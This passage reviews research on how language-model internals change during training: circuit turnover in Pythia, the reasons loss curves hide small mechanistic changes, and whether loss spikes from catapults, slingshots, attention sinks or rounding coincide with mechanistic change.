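In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) found a similar mismatch in a 3.6-million-parameter model that generates Shakespeare-style text one character at a time. Statistics of the words it generated changed abruptly, while its loss curves showed no obvious transition. They examined only the model's output, so they can't say what changed inside.

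### Changing circuits in Pythia

Several studies from 2026 examined the internals of models and tested their findings by altering parts of the model. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) has the clearest comparison of internal changes with the loss. Dahiya and Blondin gave Pythia models sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary".

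Early in training, the models preferred "John". At step 2,000, the 160-million-parameter model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in only 31.7% of sentences, below the 50% expected by chance. Its accuracy recovered soon afterwards. Meanwhile, the model's loss on a fixed sample of ordinary text fell at every checkpoint measured, from 3.73 nats at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000. Nine more runs with different seeds, initial weights or data orders all showed the same dip in accuracy.

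Dahiya and Blondin traced the dip to two computations that developed at different times. Some attention heads had already learned to copy the repeated name into the prediction. When the researchers replaced those heads' outputs with an average from other sentences, the model's preference moved toward the right name. A head that would later suppress the repeated name was still almost inactive, directing less than 1% of its attention to that name. Transplanting that head's final weights into the early model recovered 35% to 68% of the improvement that the rest of training would bring, across three model sizes.

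One mechanism harmed a particular kind of prediction, and another later corrected it. The overall loss showed neither change, because sentences that require this kind of prediction are rare and the model was improving at almost everything else.

In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) studied how Pythia models choose "is" after "The key to the cabinet" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". They found that the mechanism behind this behavior changed during training, while the behavior itself stayed much the same. Pythia-1B got 99.0% of these pairs right at step 2,000 and 94.8% at the end of training.

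The researchers measured how strongly the model preferred the right verb, then replaced the outputs of selected parts with their averages to find which parts were responsible for that preference. At the end of training, the preference was 3.48 nats. Replacing the outputs of 18 neurons and one attention head reduced it to 0.76 nats, so these parts accounted for about 78% of it.

Early in training, two heads in layer 15 contributed most, but by step 18,000 a head in layer 13 had become the most important. The neurons that detect whether the subject is singular or plural changed less. All 21 of the most important ones at step 18,000 had been among the 42 most important at step 8,000, and 20 of them were still among the 41 most important at step 50,000. Much of the circuit stayed the same, but the information passed through different heads. In all ten Pythia-410M runs, the three leading heads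 at the end of training also differed from those at step 2,000.

Yao and colleagues compared the circuit with accuracy rather than with the training loss. Still, if a model replaces one head with another that produces the same probabilities, the loss is the same by definition and cannot reveal the change, however much data is used.

### Internal changes before the output changes

The loss depends only on the probabilities a model outputs, so it can't reflect information the model computes but does not yet use in its predictions. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Pythia-1B. At step 1,000, the model's output layer turns its internal vector for "The keys to the cabinet" into a preference for "is", but the output layer from the end of training turns the same vector into a preference for "are". The early model had the information that the subject was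 plural, but its output layer didn't yet express it.

In Pythia, the output layer reorganized between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training, or roughly 1.2 to 3.3 billion tokens. Attention-head structure formed in the smaller models during an overlapping period, so a bend in the loss at that time could come from new attention heads, from the output layer starting to use older information, or from both.

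He and colleagues also trained 31-million-parameter models that differed only in the learning rate of the output layer. A higher rate made the output layer develop earlier and the behavior appear sooner, with little effect on the final loss. This is good evidence that the timing of a change in behavior depends partly on the output layer. It doesn't show that the rest of the model was already using the information, since researchers can sometimes extract information that a model doesn't use from its internal vectors.

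Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, found early signs of the induction circuit itself. They trained a two-layer model with three million parameters and used a measure called the local learning coefficient, λ. It describes how quickly the set of nearby weights with almost the same loss shrinks as the tolerance ε becomes stricter. In the simplest cases, the volume V of that set follows

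$$V(\varepsilon) \propto \varepsilon^{\lambda}$$

For the loss w₁² + w₂², the weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum form a disc of area πε, so λ is 1. If the loss is w₁² and w₂ has no effect, they form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, and λ is ½. A lower λ means the weights can vary more freely without changing the loss.

The researchers divided training into five stages at the points where this coefficient leveled off, then looked for changes inside the model. Induction heads appeared between steps 8,500 and 17,000. The heads that would later form the circuit began working together between steps 900 and 6,500, before any measurable change in the model's outputs or attention patterns.

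This result is useful because researchers can use the coefficient without knowing what they are looking for. But it only indicates that something has changed, and researchers found no significant change in the fifth stage. The model also lacked the feed-forward layers that hold most of the weights in ordinary language models.

*The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (Billa, 2026) claims to find a much earlier warning sign. Billa measured how many dimensions a model's internal vectors effectively use. In every model, this number collapsed early in training and then recovered. In Pythia-2.8B, the collapse came about 49,000 steps before the model learned a logical deduction task, but there was no such gap for easy tasks.

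The gap is weak evidence that the collapse and the later ability are connected, because the collapse happens early for all tasks and so would come before any ability the model acquires late. The deduction test also had only 26 questions. The measure may still help describe how models develop, but this result doesn't show that it can predict when a particular mechanism will form.

### How small a change the loss can register

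Much of the difference between visible and hidden changes comes down to dilution. If a new mechanism lowers the loss by Δ nats on a share p of the tokens and leaves the rest alone, the average loss falls by

$$\Delta L = p\,\Delta$$

The log of K2-Horizon's largest model gives an idea of how small a change in loss a team could detect. The project's detector uses a z-score to measure the loss's distance from its recent median, scaled so that one unit approximates a standard deviation of the ordinary step-to-step noise. In an example from *K2-Horizon*, the loss rises from 0.89 to 1.07 and the z-score is about 15. One unit is therefore about 0.012 nats, and the alarm threshold of 5 requires a rise of 0.06 nats.

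If the loss on one token in a thousand falls by 1 nat, the average loss falls by 0.001 nats. The alarm triggers only when the average loss rises, and the rise must be at least 0.06 nats.

A more patient monitor could compare the average loss in two long windows, one before the change and one after it. If each window has n steps and the noise has standard deviation σ, the standard error of the difference is σ√(2/n). Requiring the change to be at least five standard errors gives

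$$n \ge 2\left(\frac{5\sigma}{p\,\Delta}\right)^2 = 2\left(\frac{5\times 0.012}{0.001}\right)^2 = 7{,}200$$

At about 33.6 million tokens per step, the two windows together would cover nearly 500 billion tokens. The table shows how fast the requirement grows as the change gets smaller:

| Change | Fall in the average loss, nats | Steps needed in each window |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads, by the estimate above | 0.15 | 1 |
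| 1 nat on 1% of tokens | 0.01 | 72 |
| 1 nat on 0.1% of tokens | 0.001 | 7,200 |
| 0.7 nats on one token in 100,000 | 0.000007 | about 150 million |

The last row is meant to resemble the sentences about Mary and John. At the model's low point, the wrong name had an average probability of 0.0238 and the right one 0.0118. Swapping those two probabilities would lower the loss on the name by 0.7 nats. The frequency of one in 100,000 is a guess, but even if such tokens were ten times as common, each window would need about 1.5 million steps, more than the roughly 450,000 in the whole pretraining run.

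Besides noise, the ordinary decline in the loss makes a change of 0.001 nats hard to interpret. Late in the second phase of K2-Horizon's training, the loss was falling by about that much over 7,200 steps anyway. A difference of that size between the two windows would therefore not be evidence of a new mechanism unless the team could predict the ordinary decline very accurately.

The calculation also assumes that the noise is independent from one step to the next and equal in both phases of training. If neighboring steps had a correlation of 0.2, and the correlation shrank by that same factor with each additional step, each window would need about 10,800 steps. If the noise were independent but 20% higher than in the example, each window would need about 10,400. The team would also have to know where to put the boundary between the windows, because trying many possible boundaries would produce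 more false alarms.

The induction-head row is too optimistic for a different reason. If these heads formed in K2-Horizon after the same number of tokens as in the smaller models, they formed between about steps 75 and 150. The learning rate was still warming up then, and the loss was falling too quickly for any window to show steady noise. Even a large change that is easy to see on the finished curve would have been harder for a monitor to separate from everything else the model was learning at the time.

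### A fixed held-out set

Most step-to-step noise in the training loss probably comes from the text, since some batches are harder than others. A team can avoid much of this noise by measuring the loss on the same held-out text at every checkpoint, which keeps the difficulty constant.

A set of 10 million tokens would contain about 10,000 of the affected tokens in the 0.1% example, which is plenty. Measuring the loss requires no gradients, so one evaluation would take about a tenth of the compute that K2-Horizon's largest model used for a single training step.

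The weights still fluctuate from checkpoint to checkpoint. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found that the scores of one-billion-parameter models on the same ARC Challenge science questions varied by up to 1.7 percentage points within the last 30 checkpoints. Averaging neighboring checkpoints reduced this noise, and measures based on probabilities were generally more reliable than accuracy. The loss on 10 million tokens should fluctuate much less than a score on one benchmark, but a change of 0.001 nats is also very small.

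Measuring loss on a fixed set of text doesn't prevent dilution, in which changes in the rest of the loss hide a change in one ability. The loss on Dahiya and Blondin's fixed sample fell steadily while the model got worse at choosing names. More precise measurement wouldn't have helped much, because the loss fell by more than a nat over the same period for other reasons. The held-out text also has to contain the relevant patterns. If a model learns to handle a programming language that the set doesn't include, the held-out loss may not change at all.

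### Loss by token group

Dilution largely disappears if the team measures the affected tokens separately. In a batch of 33.6 million tokens, a group that makes up 0.1% of the text contains about 33,600 tokens. If their individual losses have a standard deviation of 2 nats, their average loss has a standard error of about 0.011 nats. A gain of 1 nat would then be visible in a single step, instead of requiring two windows of 7,200 steps each.

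The in-context learning score is a simple version of this idea that groups tokens by position. It works well because induction heads help most when there is a lot of earlier text to search. Other groups could be the second occurrence of a name, the digits in a sum, or closing brackets in code.

It is hard to know which groups of tokens to monitor. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) examined saved checkpoints of OPT models and found some tokens whose loss rose during training, at every model size. The researchers found no obvious pattern in these tokens' type, part of speech or position. A monitor that grouped tokens by any of those properties would have mixed them with tokens whose loss was falling. Grouping tokens by when the model learns them, as Wang and colleagues did, avoids this problem but requires the loss history that the monitor is meant to help interpret.

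Gains and losses can also cancel within a group. A group of all surnames would have included both "Dursleys", which became easier to predict when induction heads formed, and "Potter", which became harder.

Using very many groups makes it more likely that one will fit, but also produces false alarms. Suppose a program checks 10,000 groups at each of 450,000 steps and raises an alert whenever a group's loss falls by five standard errors. If the noise were normal and independent, the program would raise about 1,300 alerts by chance. Real losses have more extreme values than normal noise, so the number would probably be higher.

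A real drop in one group's loss can have different causes inside the model. If the team adds more code to the training data, the loss on code will probably fall, perhaps because the model has learned new function names or because it has formed a new circuit for tracking brackets. To tell which, researchers would have to examine the model, for example by disabling the attention heads suspected of tracking brackets and checking whether the improvement disappears.

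Nor can grouping reveal a replacement like the one in Pythia-1B if the old and new heads lead to the same predictions.

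## Whether spikes and mechanistic change coincide

The checkpoint studies start from a mechanism and look for a trace of it in the loss. Researchers can also start from a loss spike and ask whether the model computes differently afterwards. If it does, there are at least three possible explanations, and each needs its own kind of test:

- The mechanistic change caused the spike. To test this, researchers have to produce or prevent the change and see what happens to the loss.
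- The spike caused the mechanistic change. Here they have to prevent the spike and see whether the change still happens.
- The spike only did damage, and the model later recovered the computations it had before. In that case, the same parts of the model should do the same work before and after.

### Catapults and feature learning

The argument that spikes help a network learn is based mainly on catapults, which are overshoots that move the weights into a flatter region of the loss.

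Li, Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Loss Spike in Training Neural Networks*, explain how a network can enter a sharp region just by reducing its loss. Their example has two weights, x and y:

$$f(x,y) = (50x+200)\,y^2 - x + 5$$

While y is close to zero, gradient descent lowers the loss by increasing x. This also increases the curvature in the y direction, which is 100x + 400. With a learning rate of 0.002, the stability limit is a curvature of 1,000, reached at x = 6. Beyond that, y overshoots by more at every step and the loss rises sharply. Once y is more than about 0.14 from zero, the slope in x changes sign, so gradient descent moves x back toward the flatter region, where y can settle.

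Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Catapults in SGD*, argue that catapults also change which features a network uses. They measure this with the average gradient outer product:

$$M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla f(x_i)\,\nabla f(x_i)^{\top}$$

Here ∇f(x_i) is the gradient of the network's output with respect to its input, so M shows which input coordinates the output is sensitive to. If the true function depends on only 2 of 100 coordinates, its matrix has nonzero entries only for those two. A network with a similar matrix has learned to rely mainly on the same two coordinates.

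Catapults increased this similarity. Smaller batches led to more catapults, greater similarity and better test results. The batch-size result is weak evidence on its own, because smaller batches also add noise, which could help learning without any spikes.

Li and colleagues avoid that problem by computing each update from the entire data set. They found that spikes in very small networks made the input weights of different neurons turn toward the same directions, which they call condensation. If 20 neurons line up along three directions, the network behaves roughly like one with three neurons, so its computation has become simpler.

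These experiments make it plausible that a spike can cause a mechanistic change, but they used small networks on problems such as fitting a curve or classifying images. Nobody seems to have shown that a catapult created a particular attention head or circuit in a language model.

### The slingshot effect

A small network trained on a task such as modular addition often memorizes its training examples first and learns to answer unseen ones much later. Researchers call this late, fairly sudden improvement grokking. In some accounts, a sparser and more general circuit replaces the memorized solution, so grokking is a good place to look for a link between spikes and mechanistic change.

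Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022), in *The Slingshot Mechanism*, reported a link between instability and grokking. Very late in training with Adam and similar optimizers, stable and unstable periods alternated, and the norm of the last layer's weights cycled in step. In networks trained without weight decay or other regularization, grokking happened almost exclusively at the onset of these "slingshots".

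*Grokking or Glitching?* (2026) attributes the spikes to limited numerical precision. They vanished when the researchers computed only the logits and the loss in 64-bit arithmetic.

Rounding could matter here. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the correct one's logit is 17 higher than the other's. The wrong answer then has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁸, and in 32-bit arithmetic the correct answer's probability rounds to exactly 1. The gradient for the correct logit becomes zero, but a tiny gradient for the wrong logit remains. The two gradients should sum to zero, but now every step pushes the wrong logit down without pushing the correct one up.

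Adam can turn this into a large drift. With ε = 10⁻⁸, a steady gradient of 4 × 10⁻⁸ still produces about 80% of a full-sized update. In 64-bit arithmetic, the same rounding doesn't happen until the logits are about 37 apart.

The slingshot spikes are probably a numerical fault, because the test changed only the precision. It is still unclear whether a network generalizes late without them.

Two other studies suggest that mechanistic change can occur without loss spikes. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied a network that learned modular addition. Nanda's public code converts the logits to 64-bit numbers before calculating the loss, because 32-bit arithmetic had caused loss spikes. The network still generalized, and its general solution formed gradually before the test loss dropped. Those experiments relied on weight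 decay, but Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, produced grokking (delayed generalization) without weight decay after they addressed rounding errors in the softmax.

So the spikes aren't necessary for the new mechanism, but they may still have helped in the original slingshot experiments. If rounding had reduced most of a network's gradients to zero, a burst of instability could have made the network start learning again.

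Catapults can happen in exact arithmetic and with plain gradient descent, so the precision result doesn't refute the work on them. Li and colleagues also saw spikes in an image classifier trained on squared error, a loss that doesn't use a softmax and so can't have softmax rounding errors.

It also says little about most spikes in pretraining, because language models don't become that confident on ordinary text.

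### Attention that collapses onto a few tokens

Sometimes "mechanistic change" and "numerical instability" both describe part of the same failure, because a structure inside the model makes the training unstable.

Attention is the clearest case. If a head gives position j a share a_j of its attention, the entropy

$$H = -\sum_j a_j \ln a_j$$

measures how widely the attention is spread. Equal attention to 1,000 tokens gives 6.9, and attention to a single token gives 0. Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*, found that very low entropy and unstable training tended to occur together in models for images, speech and translation.

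One experiment tested for a causal link by suddenly making all the attention logits in an image transformer ten times larger. After the increase at epoch 10, during warm-up, the entropy in the first layer fell sharply, the sharpness passed the stability limit and training became unstable. After the same increase at epoch 50, the entropy fell less and the model recovered, though it ended up less accurate than a model trained without the increase.

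This is evidence that a change in a model's computation can cause instability, since the researchers made the change themselves. But their change was much more abrupt than any that training would normally make in one step. The difference between epochs 10 and 50 suggests that the same internal change could be visible in the loss at one time and much less visible at another.

An attention head can have low entropy and still work properly. An induction head, for example, should put nearly all its attention on one token when a passage repeats. A team that saw entropy drop in a few heads would therefore need to test whether those heads had become useful or had stopped responding to the text.

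### Attention sinks and rounding

An attention sink is a token, often the first in the text, that receives a large share of attention regardless of its meaning. Qiu and Yao (2025), in *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*, connect sinks to a failure that users of GPT-2 training code had reported for more than two years. When they trained a 12-layer model with FlashAttention in bfloat16, the loss exploded after several thousand steps.

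Qiu and Yao recorded the batches from a failed run and replayed them in the same order while changing one part of the calculation at a time. FlashAttention in the second layer alone was enough to reproduce the failure. Computing the output of six of that layer's 12 heads in float32 was enough to prevent it. They describe the failure this way:

1. Before the softmax divides by the total, it gives the highest-scoring position a value of exactly 1. If several positions tie, they all get 1.
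2. The head multiplies these values by entries of the value vectors, which carry the information it copies, and adds up the results. In the affected dimensions most entries are negative, and rounding to bfloat16 tends to make the sum too negative. In one example, −4.704 becomes −4.719.
3. The errors distort the gradient of the query weights in a similar direction for different tokens and at different steps, so they accumulate.
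4. The query weights grow abnormally, and eventually the loss explodes.

The fix changes the number subtracted before the softmax when attention scores are tied, which keeps every value below 1 and makes no difference in exact arithmetic. With this change, the 12-layer model trained stably for 600,000 steps. Attention sinks make the failure more likely because their high scores more often produce values of exactly 1.

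In this case, the explosion required both rounding errors and something the model had learned. The same attention pattern was harmless with more precise arithmetic, and the rounding errors would have been less likely to build up without the similarity across tokens and training steps. But Qiu and Yao didn't show that the loss exploded when a sink formed. A sink could be present for thousands of steps before the accumulated errors caused visible harm.

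Sinks are also common in models that train well, so treating every new sink as a warning would cause false alarms. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) trained seven-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens with different settings. (Their "spikes" are extreme activations inside the model, not jumps in the loss.) A measure of how common sinks were rose from 18.6% at the lowest learning rate to 51.5% at the learning rate that gave the best predictions. Doubling the training tokens raised it from 46.0% to 63.3%.

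### Outlier features and shrinking embeddings

Attention sinks usually appear together with extreme activations, but Sun and colleagues separated the two by adding an extra normalization step after each block. This cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 520, while the measure of sinks barely changed and the model's predictions improved slightly. The extreme values were evidently an unnecessary side effect of the architecture.

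He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, came to a similar conclusion about outlier features, which are neurons whose activations are far larger than the average in their layer. If s_j is the typical size of neuron j's activation and the layer has d neurons, they measure outliers with

$$\mathrm{Kurt} = \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_j s_j^4}{\left(\frac{1}{d}\sum_j s_j^2\right)^2}$$

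The result is 1 if all neurons are equally active and d if a single neuron dominates.

Outliers make a model much more sensitive to rounding. Converting a trained standard model with 125 million parameters to 8-bit arithmetic raised its perplexity from 16.0 to 63.4. For a version with a redesigned architecture and a different optimizer, both chosen to reduce outliers, perplexity rose only from 14.71 to 14.87. This comparison doesn't show that outliers cause loss spikes, because the conversion took place after training.

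The redesigned architecture has no standard normalization layers, and it needed some limit on the attention logits to train stably. At 1.2 billion parameters, it predicted text as well as the standard design. Outlier features are therefore no more essential than the extreme activations, and a change in their size doesn't mean the model has learned something new.

Instability can build up without any mechanistic change, as in the embeddings of OLMo 2. The model's developers found that weight decay shrinks the embeddings during training, so they stopped applying it to them. A smaller embedding gives the first layer the same normalized input but lets larger gradients pass back, as in the analysis by Takase and colleagues. The model's updates can therefore become more likely to destabilize training even if its computation stays the same.

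### What a spike damages

*Every FLOP Counts* reports near-random benchmark scores for some wide spikes. These scores don't show that the mechanisms behind the lost abilities have disappeared, because the mechanisms may still work while another part of the model masks their output.

Chen and colleagues found signs of this in their 162-million-parameter model. In the failed "Commandery" prediction, the logits had a standard deviation of 122. When a comma replaced "Command", the standard deviation was 7, which is typical for that model outside spikes, and the top predictions were ordinary words such as "the", "in" and "however". The weights were the same in both cases, so much of what the model had learned about English had survived. The researchers examined only a few altered contexts in detail, so this doesn't show how much of the text was affected.

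Li and colleagues offer an explanation for such fast recoveries. They trained a network with 20 hidden neurons to fit a curve, and compared its output at the peak of a spike with its output afterward. The difference was mostly a broad, smooth shift, and was smoother than the difference produced by a random change of the same size to the weights. Networks tend to learn smooth patterns before fine detail, so the spike had mainly disturbed what the network could relearn quickly. That would explain why the loss fell much faster after the spike than it had from the same height at the start of training.

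Some spikes cause lasting changes in the weights. *Initialization of Large Language Models via Reparameterization to Mitigate Loss Spikes* (2024) tracked the size of each update relative to its weight matrix, ‖ΔW‖/‖W‖, in 13-billion-parameter models. After loss spikes, this ratio was lower for two kinds of matrices in almost all the layers examined. The researchers think these matrices had caused the spikes, because their weights were small relative to the updates.

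The loss itself can also stay higher after a spike. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports that some jumps in the loss of MIST, a chemistry model, never reversed. It calls them "irreversible steps" and diagnoses the problem from the attention and feed-forward weights. Such measurements can show which weights changed, but researchers would have to disable or replace parts of the model to find out whether its computation changed too.

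### Two PolyPythias runs with loss spikes

PolyPythias provides the most direct comparison in language models. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained nine additional copies of each of five small Pythia models, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with different random seeds. Most copies of a model developed similarly. Among the 410-million-parameter models, the runs with seeds 3 and 4 had loss spikes and did worse on benchmarks afterwards.

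Yao and colleagues included these two runs in their study of how models choose between "is" and "are". At each checkpoint, they looked for the smallest group of top-ranked neurons that passed two tests. Replacing the group's activations with averages had to remove at least half of the model's preference for the right verb, and swapping in activations from a sentence with the opposite subject number had to move the preference at least halfway toward the other verb.

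These groups normally shrink during training. In the two outlier runs, they suddenly grew again at the time of the loss spikes, and by the end of training they contained almost none of the original neurons:

| Run | Loss spike | Neurons at step 50,000 | Neurons at step 143,000 | Neurons in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 3 | Step 83,000 | 12 | 30 | 0 of a possible 12 |
| Seed 4 | Step 123,000 | 35 | 255 | 1 of a possible 35 |
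| The eight other runs, combined | Not outliers | 9 to 58 per run | 6 to 58 per run | 139 of a possible 142 |

If spikes and neuron turnover were unrelated, the chance that the same two runs out of ten would have both would be 1 in 45. This suggests a link, but two runs are very few. The overlap figures compare checkpoints 93,000 steps apart, so they don't show when the turnover happened. The link to the spikes therefore depends on the sudden growth in the groups.

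Seed 3 kept its ability to choose the right verb, so a test of verb choice alone would have missed the replacement. Its group of neurons shrank again over the remaining 60,000 steps. Seed 4 lost much of the ability and relearned it, but it had only 20,000 steps left and finished with a large, diffuse group.

The attention heads are less informative. The leading head for this task differed between step 2,000 and the end of training in both outlier runs, but also in four of the other eight runs.

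Most likely, something destructive happened at the spike and the models rebuilt the same ability with other neurons. The turnover in neurons probably didn't cause the spike, because a few dozen neurons that help with verb agreement affect too little of the text to make the average loss jump. However, a larger internal change could have caused both the spike and the turnover, and Yao and colleagues didn't test the cause.

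A rerun could help settle this. Researchers could start seed 3 from a checkpoint before step 83,000, lower the learning rate until the spike no longer happened, and check whether the 12 neurons kept their role. They would also need to apply the same learning rate to a run that never spiked, because the lower rate alone could preserve the neurons' role.

### The K2-65B checkpoint pairs

LLM360's paired checkpoints from K2-65B allow a similar comparison in a much larger model, but no published study appears to have compared the internals of these pairs.

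Both members of a pair descend from the same checkpoint, so a given attention head should have the same position and, at first, the same role in each. Researchers could run the repeated-random-token test for induction heads on both models, and the verb test as well. They could then transplant one layer at a time from the normal model into the one in the spike:

- If one or two layers restored most of the predictions, the damage would be local and the other mechanisms would probably be intact.
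- If no small set of layers helped, but the same heads still passed their tests, the likely problem would be a mismatch in scale between many layers.
- If different heads had taken over a job that the old heads still did in the normal model, the model would have replaced a mechanism during the spike.

The comparison would need a control, ideally a second normal run from checkpoint 160, because two runs from the same checkpoint develop differently even if neither spikes. Without that second run, researchers could at least measure how much the first normal run changed over the same number of tokens.

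The pairs are better suited to finding the effects of a spike than its cause. The published checkpoints from the first spike are too far apart to show whether a mechanism broke just before the loss jumped or just after. They also stop partway through the spike, so they can't show whether the old mechanisms would have come back. The shorter second spike is the better place to look for recovery, if the published files extend past its end.
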